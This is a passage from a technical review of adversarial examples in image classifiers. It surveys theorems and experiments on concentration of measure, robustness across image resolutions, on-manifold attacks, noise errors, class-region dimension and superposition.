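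The fragile network has much smaller weights. With n = 500, each unit's squared hidden weights and bias add up to 0.002, compared with 1.008 in the robust network. Almost all of the difference comes from the bias, which keeps the units from responding to one another's points.

The general theorem applies to every network that satisfies the first-order conditions, whatever its width or starting weights. Those conditions make each unit's weight vector a weighted sum of training points. The perturbation z is proportional to the sum of all positive training points minus the sum of all negative ones. Because the points are nearly perpendicular, subtracting z from a positive point lowers the input to every unit with a positive output weight and raises the input to every unit with a negative one. Adding z to a negative point has the reverse effect. Because z depends only on the training data, it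 also causes errors in other networks trained on the same points.

If there are m training points and each label has a fixed share of them, z has length of order √(n/m). For perpendicular points, m can be proportional to n, and z then has bounded length. For random points on the sphere, the theorem allows only about √n/log n of them, and z then has length n^(1/4), up to logarithmic factors. Rescaled to the unit sphere, this length is n^(−1/4), which shrinks more slowly than the 1/√n for random networks. Vardi and colleagues also prove that some networks resist perturbations of length up to a constant fraction of √n on the same data.

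The theorem requires m to be at most (n + 1)/(3(p + 1)), where p is the largest absolute dot product between two different training points. In 500 dimensions, that typically allows only about four random points.

In experiments, the effect persisted far beyond this limit. With up to n^1.5 training points and n between 100 and 1,000, perturbations much shorter than √n along a single direction still fooled the network on every training point whose score was close to the minimum. At least 92 percent of the training points had such scores. Varying the network's width from 100 to 8,000 units made almost no difference. However, the labels were random, so the networks could only memorise them.

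### Clusters, test points and slow convergence

The theorem also covers only the training points. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) extends it to new data. The data come in clusters, and only the cluster centres, not the individual points, need to be nearly perpendicular, so the training set can be any size. The trained network labels new points accurately, but a single small perturbation fools it on most of them, even though a robust network exists. This is close to what Gilmer and colleagues observed on the spheres.

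This result again relies on a strong assumption about dimension. If the clusters are as wide as their distance from the origin, the stated condition requires at least about 1.4 million dimensions, even for two clusters with exactly perpendicular centres, though it requires fewer for narrower clusters.

Gradient training doesn't always favour fragile networks. *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* (Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran, 2026) describes a result by Min and Vidal in which replacing ReLU with a polynomial version leads gradient flow to robust networks on clustered data. The paper also analyses the smallest interesting case, a ReLU network with two hidden units trained on two points, at −1 and 1 on a line, and shows that gradient descent converges to the most robust boundary, halfway between them.

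But the boundary approaches the midpoint extremely slowly. For almost all starting weights, its distance from the midpoint after t steps is proportional to 1/ln t. If the distance is 0.1 after a thousand steps, halving it takes a million steps, and reducing it to 0.01 takes 10³⁰. The boundary's position is a ratio whose numerator settles at a constant set by the starting weights and whose denominator grows only as ln t. A network can therefore be far from robust after any practical amount of training, even if it is perfectly robust in the limit. Smorodinsky and colleagues expect larger networks to converge no faster, but they prove the rate only for this network.

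### Networks trained on the two-sphere task

None of these theorems directly covers the networks of Gilmer and colleagues. The ReLU networks in the random-network theorems have no biases, so they can't separate the spheres. The theorems about trained networks assume one hidden layer, a fixed training set and gradient flow. Vardi and colleagues also require the points with the minimum score to have equal norms. The main ReLU network in Gilmer and colleagues' 2018 paper meets none of these conditions. Smorodinsky and colleagues caution that guarantees derived from gradient flow may not hold for Adam, which Gilmer and colleagues used.

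Training appears to have pushed the boundary farther from typical points than it is in a random network. The errors in the trained ReLU network were 0.18 away on average, about five times the 0.036 at which a random two-layer ReLU network changes its label.

A one-step search can fail, however, when the gradient is mostly radial. One example is a quadratic network with half of its coefficients at 1.1 and half at 0.492, where the search starts from a point on the inner sphere with half of its squared length along each group of axes. After one step along the full gradient and rescaling back to the sphere, the sum S that decides the label stays below 0.9987 for any step length. An error requires S to exceed 1, so a single step never finds one.

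If the search first removes the radial part of the gradient, one step of length 0.39 finds an error, even though the network mislabels only about 1 in 10³⁴ random points. The network is nearly linear along the surface over this distance. Extending the initial slope in a straight line predicts an error after 0.34 radians, and the actual distance is 0.37 radians.

We don't know whether the same is true of the trained ReLU network. Gilmer and colleagues used searches of up to 1,000 small steps, which would succeed whether the function was strongly curved or nearly linear.

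## Measurements on natural images

The theorems so far all assume data with a known mathematical description, such as points on a sphere or the outputs of a smooth generator. Nobody has such a description of photographs, so we have to measure whether images are concentrated in the way the sphere is.

### How far away can 1 percent of the digits be?

Gilmer and colleagues made a first measurement on MNIST, the standard collection of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits. They looked for an error set that holds 1 percent of the digits and is as far as possible from the rest. The best such set on the sphere is a cap, so they tried half-spaces, which are the regions on one side of a flat cut through the 784-dimensional space of images.

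On the sphere, the average distance from a point to a half-space containing 1 percent of the points is the same whichever direction the half-space faces. Direction matters for images of digits, which vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. Principal component analysis, which ranks perpendicular directions by how much the data vary along them, shows that the first 100 directions account for most of the variance. Gilmer and colleagues took the direction of greatest variance and positioned a half-space along it to contain 1 percent of the training images. This half-space also contained 1 percent of the test images, and the average distance from a test image to it was 6.59. A half-space facing a direction of low variance contained only 0.01 percent of the images, yet the average distance to it was 0.084.

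The stretching has a large effect on distance. MNIST pixels have a total variance of about 53 on a brightness scale of 0 to 1. If the data were normally distributed with that variance spread evenly over all 784 directions, as it is on a sphere, the average distance from a data point to a half-space containing 1 percent of the data would be only about 0.6.

Fixing the half-space on the training images and measuring it on the test images guards against using an error set that is just a list of test images. A set made up of 1 percent of the test images would be far from most other images, but its real error rate would be close to zero, because a finite list of images has practically no probability under the true distribution.

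An ordinary convolutional network that Gilmer and colleagues trained had an error rate of 0.7 percent and an average distance of 1.3, about a fifth of the 6.59 that is possible at a 1 percent error rate. A classifier of digits can therefore become much more robust without becoming more accurate. On the sphere, trained networks were already close to the largest distance possible at their error rate. A theorem about MNIST that covers every classifier, as the sphere theorem does, cannot set the limit at a 1 percent error rate below 6.59.

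Adversarial training, which trains a network on adversarial examples found during training, had already produced a network with an error rate of 1.4 percent and a measured average distance to the nearest error of 5.0. This network made twice as many errors as the ordinary one, but they were almost four times as far away. Gilmer and colleagues expected the true distance to be somewhat smaller, and other researchers had found errors just beyond the distance used in training.

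No real network's error set is a half-space, so a stricter limit could hold for the kinds of boundary that training produces. Gilmer and colleagues suggested looking for one.

### Estimating concentration from a sample

A single half-space shows only that a distance of 6.59 is possible, and some other shape might be farther away. In *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019) turned the search for such shapes into a general method. Given an error rate α and a perturbation size ε, they look for the set that contains at least a share α of the images and has as few images as possible within ε of it. The share of images within ε of that set is a lower bound on the share an attacker can push into error, for any classifier with an error rate of at least α.

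A search over all possible sets would fail in the same way as before. It would pick tiny balls around a few sample images, which together contain 1 percent of the sample, and find almost no other images nearby. Mahloujifar and colleagues therefore allow only simple shapes. For attacks that limit the change to each pixel, the candidate error set is everything outside a collection of T boxes. They prove that the estimate converges to the true value if T grows slowly enough as the sample grows.

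The proof requires the widened set to be simple too. Boxes meet this condition, because widening the error set by ε shrinks each box. For error sets defined by a neural network, nobody knew how complicated the widened set could be, so the method doesn't apply to them.

On several image collections, including MNIST and the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10, Mahloujifar and colleagues found that in most settings the best robustly trained networks of the time were far more vulnerable than this limit requires. They concluded that concentration is not the only reason for adversarial examples. Apart from sampling error, searching only simple shapes can overestimate the unavoidable vulnerability but not underestimate it, so the true gap was at least as large. They also pointed out that a set with few images around it may not be the error set of any classifier a learning algorithm could find.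 *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (2021) uses half-spaces to estimate the same limit.

### Digits made larger

These estimates come from tiny images, but the sphere theorem describes what happens as the dimension n grows. Shafahi and colleagues varied n by training networks on digits enlarged by replacing each pixel with a block of identical pixels. Their theorem implies that the limits on robustness simply scale with the image when it is enlarged this way.

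Ordinary networks did not follow this pattern. Those trained on enlarged digits were far easier to fool than the one trained on the originals. Since the fundamental limits had not changed, Shafahi and colleagues attributed the difference to training. Adversarially trained networks matched the pattern. The length of the perturbations they withstood about doubled from 28 by 28 pixels to 56 by 56, and doubled again at 112 by 112.

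Shafahi and colleagues suspect that these hardened networks operate near the fundamental limit, but the doubling is weak evidence for that. Averaging each block turns any classifier of the original digits into one that withstands perturbations twice as long, so training that finds equivalent classifiers at each size would produce the same curves however robust those classifiers were. The suspicion also needn't conflict with the gap that Mahloujifar and colleagues measured with the error-region definition, because Shafahi and colleagues use the corrupted-instance definition, which limits even perfect classifiers.

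Shafahi and colleagues also compared 56-by-56-pixel images of digits, which have 3,136 dimensions, with CIFAR-10 photographs, which have 3,072. The photographs were far easier to attack, with or without adversarial training. Dimension can't explain this difference, since the two are nearly equal. The researchers attribute it to the greater variety of the photographs, which are less tightly packed around simple shapes.

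### Photographs at several resolutions

Repeating pixels adds dimensions but no detail. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, from June 2026, went the other way. It started from large images and shrank them to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels on each side, so that the same pictures were available with between 12,288 and 480,000 colour values. There were three collections:

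- 4,500 photographs of vegetable seeds in 15 classes,
- 15,000 photographs of food in 30 classes,
- 17,411 AI-generated images, where the task is to tell which of ten image generators made each one.

For each collection and resolution, the researchers trained four network architectures in four ways, for a total of 192 networks. The four ways were normal training, adversarial training, training with inputs cleaned by JPEG compression, and training with inputs cleaned by a denoising network.

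The researchers first measured how much space each class occupies by enclosing all its images in a box aligned with their principal components. They expressed the box's volume as e^(−λn), where n is the number of dimensions. A larger λ means a smaller box, and e^(−λ) is the geometric mean of its side lengths. The method needs more images than dimensions, so they made at least 30,000 variants of the images in each class by flipping, rotating, cropping and filtering them, and used resolutions of only 32 to 96 pixels.

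Between 32 and 96 pixels, the average λ rose from 0.80 to 2.91 for the seeds, from 0.82 to 2.27 for food, and from 1.28 to 2.70 for the generated images. Classes shrank faster than exponentially as the dimension grew. At 96 pixels, a typical box for a class of seeds was about 0.05 wide in each direction and had a volume of about 10^(−35,000).

Shafahi and colleagues' theorem for the cube gives no useful guarantee on such data, because the guarantee weakens in proportion to the peak density of a class, which is at least 1 divided by the volume of the box. The guarantee is vacuous unless the mean squared change per colour value exceeds about λ/π. At 64 pixels, λ averages 1.82 for the seeds, so the mean squared change would have to exceed about 0.58, where a change from black to white counts as 1. Attacks on the most robust network needed a mean squared change of only 0.00067.

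The rise in λ is probably somewhat exaggerated. Images at 96 pixels have 27,648 dimensions, and there are often only about 30,000 of them. When the two numbers are this close, a sample makes the narrowest directions look narrower than they are. For independent, normally distributed data, this effect would raise λ by about 0.36 between 32 and 96 pixels. The measured rises are between 1.4 and 2.1, so most of the trend would remain, although the variants are not independent.

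Robustness doesn't necessarily get easier to achieve when classes take up less volume. Repeating pixels reduces the volume of every class to zero but leaves the relative robustness of the best classifier unchanged. In the theorem of Pal and colleagues, small volume is a necessary condition for a robust classifier but not a sufficient one. The sufficient condition is that the classes are well separated, which is intractable to check for real images.

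The researchers therefore attacked each network to find the size of perturbation needed to fool it on 90 percent of the images it had classified correctly. The table gives this size for the most robust network at each resolution. The first number is the typical change to a colour value, in the 255 brightness steps of an ordinary image file. The number in brackets is the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation, with each colour value scaled from 0 to 1.

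| Images | 64 × 64 | 128 × 128 | 256 × 256 | 400 × 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vegetable seeds | 6.6 (2.9) | 2.6 (2.2) | 2.2 (3.8) | 1.7 (4.6) |
| Food | 4.5 (2.0) | 3.1 (2.7) | 2.4 (4.1) | 1.9 (5.2) |
| AI-generated | 2.2 (0.9) | 1.6 (1.4) | 0.6 (1.1) | 0.5 (1.3) |

The change per value, which the paper reports as a mean squared error, falls at every step in all three collections. It falls by a factor of about 6 for food, 15 for the seeds and 22 for the generated images. Forcing the network to give a particular wrong label took a larger change, with an average mean squared error about two to four times as high.

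Although the change per value is smaller at 400 pixels than at 64, the Euclidean length of the perturbations is greater in all three collections. If photographs behaved like digits with repeated pixels, the length would grow 6.25-fold from 64 to 400 pixels and the change per value would stay the same. If they were spread evenly over the cube, a fixed length would be enough at any resolution, so the change per value could fall 6.25-fold. The measured lengths grew by factors of 1.6, 2.6 and 1.3, so photographs fall between these two cases. Some undefended networks did even worse than the second case. For example, the length for a ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, fell by almost half on the generated images.

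So adversarial examples became easier to make in the data to which the concentration theorems do not apply. The paper leaves open whether the cause is the geometry, the data or the networks, and several features of the experiment make this hard to settle.

The adversarial training used a step size of 0.01 and 200 steps at every resolution. If the program normalised its steps, as such attacks usually do, no training perturbation could be longer than 2. The training would have been six times weaker, relative to the image, at 400 pixels than at 64. This could explain part of the fall in the hardened networks, which are most of those in the table, but not the fall in the undefended ones.

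One of the four architectures uses CLIP, a network trained to match images with text, and first resizes every image to 224 by 224 pixels. Although the network's input size is therefore fixed, the mean squared error needed to fool the undefended version on the food photographs still fell more than sixfold as the original images got larger. A likely reason is that a 400-pixel image can be altered in finer patterns than a 64-pixel image.

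Finally, the perturbations come from one type of gradient attack, so the true minimum may be smaller than the measured one, and the gap may vary with resolution. Changes of half a brightness step might also be lost in an ordinary image file, which stores only whole steps.

### Searching along an estimated manifold

All these attacks can produce images outside the set of natural images. The sphere-constrained search has no exact counterpart for photographs, because the manifold of photographs is unknown and points can't be projected onto it. Stutz and colleagues avoided the projection by searching over the inputs of a generator.

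The attack first finds a latent code z, the input from which the generator g produces the image, and then searches for a change ζ to the code that maximises the classifier's loss on g(z + ζ). It limits each entry of ζ to 0.3 and follows the gradient for up to 40 steps, with five random starts. Every image the search visits is an output of the generator, so the search stays on the generator's manifold.

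By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to z depends only on the part of the image gradient that lies along the manifold. The search discards the rest, just as rescaling removes the radial part of a step on the sphere.

For artificial letters, the generator was exact. Its code was the shift, shear, scale and rotation applied to a letter, and the search left the letter and font unchanged. For handwritten characters, pictures of clothing and photographs of faces, Stutz and colleagues trained a separate generator for each class to keep the true label fixed, since a generator trained only on eights should produce only eights.

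The errors look like meaningful edits, whereas ordinary adversarial changes look like random noise. One edit removes the tail of a handwritten 8, and another removes the collar of a pullover. The edits usually change the pixels more than ordinary attacks do, although the edited images still look similar to the originals. Some of these images may not lie on the true manifold, because the trained generators are imperfect. For instance, one irregular letter A does not look like something the exact generative process would produce.

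For the artificial letters, the point on the manifold nearest to an ordinary adversarial example was nearly always the original image, which means the attack left the manifold at about a right angle. This is weak evidence that attacks exploit the space outside the manifold, because a random direction would also be nearly perpendicular to it. In 784 dimensions, a random direction is typically only about 6 or 7 degrees from perpendicular to a 10-dimensional surface, because 774 of the 784 directions lead off the surface. On the two spheres, only one of the 500 directions leads off the surface.

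Stutz and colleagues also trained networks on sets of 250 to 40,000 images. More data made errors on the manifold rarer but had little effect on ordinary adversarial examples. They conclude that robustness on the manifold is essentially the same as accuracy on new data, and that training on the on-manifold errors improves accuracy. This link between robustness and accuracy is the closest counterpart in images to the relation between error rate and distance on the sphere, but it doesn't cover the errors that ordinary attacks find, which lie off the manifold.

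Later searches gave conflicting results on how common on-manifold errors are. In 2022, Kindermans and Staats found few in computer-generated drawings. Another 2022 paper, which had to approximate the manifold, reported more success searching on it than off it.

### Errors under random noise

Photographs may not be concentrated, but adding random noise to any single photograph produces a distribution that is. If we add independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every colour value, the isoperimetric inequality for normal data applies exactly. Gilmer and colleagues had noted that good image classifiers still make errors under strong, visible noise, and suggested that these errors might be connected to adversarial examples. Ford and colleagues investigated this possible connection in 2019.

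Suppose a network mislabels 1 percent of the noisy copies of an image when σ is 0.1. The inequality then implies that at least half of the noisy copies are within 2.33σ, or 0.23, of an error. The noise has a length of about 5.5 for a CIFAR-10 photograph with 3,072 colour values, or 24 times that distance. It is about 39, or 167 times that distance, for a photograph with 150,528 values, a common input size for larger networks. A modest error rate under visible noise therefore implies that errors exist at distances invisible by comparison.

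The inequality guarantees this for the noisy copies but not for the clean image. If a network failed only on the 1 percent of copies with the longest noise, the clean image would be more than 5 away from the nearest error. If the boundary were flat instead, the same error rate would put the clean image 2.33σ from it. Ford and colleagues compared error rates in noise with distances to the nearest error for trained image classifiers, and found that the nearest errors were about as far from clean images as they would be if the boundary were flat.

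They also found that adversarial training reduces errors under noise, and that training on noisy images gives some protection against adversarial examples. Testing a network on noisy images is therefore a useful check on a proposed defence. If the defence appears to increase the distance to the nearest adversarial example but the network fails just as often under noise, the attack may have missed closer examples.

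Here the relation between error rate and distance carries over from the sphere to photographs, but the relevant error rate is the one measured under noise. This rate can be substantial even when the error rate on clean photographs is tiny.

### How much of image space belongs to one class?

The sphere theorem takes the error set as given and doesn't explain why a network would have errors all over image space. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) examined a network's perceptual manifold for a class, which they define as all inputs to which the network gives that class a probability above 0.9. This region includes images that don't look like anything recognizable.

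To sample it, they start from an image of pure noise, with every colour value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. They follow the gradient that raises the probability of the class, clip any value that leaves the range, and stop when the probability passes 0.9. From up to a million such samples they compute two measures of dimension:

- The participation ratio is (Σλᵢ)²/Σλᵢ², where λᵢ is the variance of the samples along the i-th principal component. If the variance is spread equally over d directions and is zero in the others, the ratio is d.
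- The nearest-neighbour estimate compares each sample's distance to its closest neighbour with the distance to its second closest. The more dimensions there are, the more alike these distances become. With too few samples it comes out too low, so it only gives a lower bound.

For an undefended CIFAR-10 network with 94.78 percent accuracy, the participation ratio of the network's region was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for the natural images of a class. The nearest-neighbour estimate was at least 500 dimensions for the network's region and about 20 for the natural images. On larger photographs, the participation ratio was more than 130,000 out of 150,528 for a standard ResNet-50, compared with about 20 for natural images. CLIP gave a similar result for descriptions of bedrooms and other scenes, and also for a string of random letters.

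A network's output is continuous, so any input with a probability above 0.9 is surrounded by a small ball of inputs that also exceed 0.9. The region therefore has all 3,072 dimensions for every network, however robust. The participation ratio measures how evenly the samples are spread, and the samples began as noise. A million images of pure noise would have a participation ratio of about 3,063, so the result of 3,060 mainly shows that the search barely had to change the noise, because almost any noise image is close to another that the network classifies as a cat with high confidence.

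Salvatore and colleagues explain why high dimension should mean short distances with a toy model. They replace the region with a d-dimensional ellipsoid placed at random in the D-dimensional cube of images and ask how far a random point is from it. For two random points in the cube, the squared difference in each coordinate averages 1/6. In the D − d directions that the ellipsoid does not extend into, nothing can reduce this difference, so they contribute (D − d)/6 to the squared distance. In the other d directions, the point is about √(d/6) from the ellipsoid's centre, and the ellipsoid covers part of the way. If R is the root mean square of its half-widths, the expected squared distance is about

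(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)².

With D = 3,072, it is about 500 for an ellipsoid of few dimensions. With half-widths between 6 and 30, it falls to about 50 for one that has them all. (The formula itself gives only 11 in the second case, because it treats the ellipsoid as a sphere. The value of 50 comes from simulation.)

The toy model correctly predicts the direction of the effect but not its size. A squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, whereas the usual attack on CIFAR-10 can move an image by at most 1.7, since it may change each value by no more than 8 of the 255 brightness steps. The ellipsoid's dimension alone therefore doesn't bring it within an attacker's reach.

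### Robust networks have smaller regions

If large regions cause adversarial examples, the regions should be smaller in robust networks. Salvatore and colleagues tested this on 18 networks from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that ranks networks by robust accuracy. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network labels correctly and continues to label correctly when a fixed set of strong attacks alters them within the 8-step limit. Stronger attacks may exist, so the measured share is an upper bound on the true share.

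Networks with higher robust accuracy had regions of lower dimension. Four of the networks illustrate the range of robust accuracy, with 0 percent for the undefended network, 43.21 and 60.04 percent for two hardened ones from 2020, and 71.07 percent for one from 2023. In the most robust networks the participation ratio was about 250, still 25 times that of natural images. The ratio varied between classes and was lowest in the 2023 network's regions for horse, dog and deer, at 140, 133 and 80. Samples from these regions are recognisable as those animals, while samples from nearly all other regions look like noise.

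The distance from a noise image to the region also grew as the region's dimension fell. The squared distance was close to zero for the regions of highest dimension and about 600 for those of lowest dimension. Distances from natural images of other classes were slightly shorter but followed the same order. In a check on larger photographs, robust networks again had regions of lower dimension.

A correlation across 18 networks doesn't show which property causes the other. The designers trained these networks to resist attacks, not to have regions of low dimension, and that training may have changed both properties.

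The measured dimension might also fall simply because the search travels farther. If a network's output changes easily, the search stops close to its starting noise and the samples keep almost all of the noise's spread. The search has to travel farther when the output is harder to change, and samples from different starting points then end up sharing the patterns that the network responds to. For the most robust networks, it went farther than the typical distance between two noise images, which is √512. Both correlations might therefore reflect only the difficulty of pushing robust networks from one label to another.

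An experiment could distinguish between these possibilities by training networks to have low-dimensional regions, without using adversarial examples, and then attacking them. Salvatore and colleagues propose lowering the dimension to make networks more robust, but the measurements on the 18 networks don't test this proposal.

In *Understanding the Geometry of Deep Learning with Decision Boundary Volume*, Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026) estimated the surface area of networks' decision boundaries. They found that more accurate convolutional networks have smaller boundaries, but the relation was less stable for fully connected networks.

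### Non-robust features and superposition

Two other explanations concern what a network learns rather than the shape of its regions. The first is that images contain patterns that predict the label but that people can't see. A network trained only for accuracy will tend to use these non-robust features, and an attacker can change them without visibly changing the image. The main evidence is an experiment by Ilyas and colleagues (2019), described in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025). Ilyas and colleagues altered images so that a network misclassified them, then trained a new network on the altered images, labelled with the first network's wrong answers. To a person, the whole training set looked mislabelled, yet the new network classified ordinary images correctly, so the alterations must have carried information about the classes. This is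 hard to explain if adversarial examples are only stray points in an error set that happens to be nearby.

Ignoring certain features could still explain why the whole region of a robust network shrinks, though Salvatore and colleagues argue that it would not. A network that can no longer rely on faint patterns responds only to large, coherent ones, and samples that must contain such patterns will vary in fewer directions.

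Gorton and Lewis favour superposition as the explanation for adversarial examples. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions. The features' directions then can't all be perpendicular, so each feature slightly activates others. On normal inputs few features are active and this interference is small. An attacker can slightly activate many features, chosen so that their small effects on the same target add up. Goodfellow and colleagues' linearity argument works the same way, but the small effects come from pixels instead of overlapping features.

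The link between superposition (representing more features than there are dimensions) and adversarial vulnerability was tested on small networks that compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and then reconstruct them. When features were active less often, the networks represented more of them and generally became more vulnerable. Adversarial training had the opposite effect, and in one comparison the ordinary network had twice as much interference between features as the adversarially trained one. In a ResNet-18, a smaller relative of the ResNet-50, superposition could be measured only indirectly, by using a second network to separate the activity into features. This separation worked better on robust versions of the ResNet-18. In the last group of layers, images altered by a multi-step attack activated 2.8 times as many features as the originals.

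Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that they can't vary superposition directly in a real network, so they can't say how much of the network's vulnerability superposition causes. Superposition also can't be the only cause of adversarial examples. The quadratic network of Gilmer and colleagues had 1,000 hidden units for 500 inputs, enough to represent them without superposition, and it still made errors on the spheres after training on a million points.

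Both explanations are largely compatible with the geometric one, because they concern why a network makes errors, and the isoperimetric theorems simply assume that it does.
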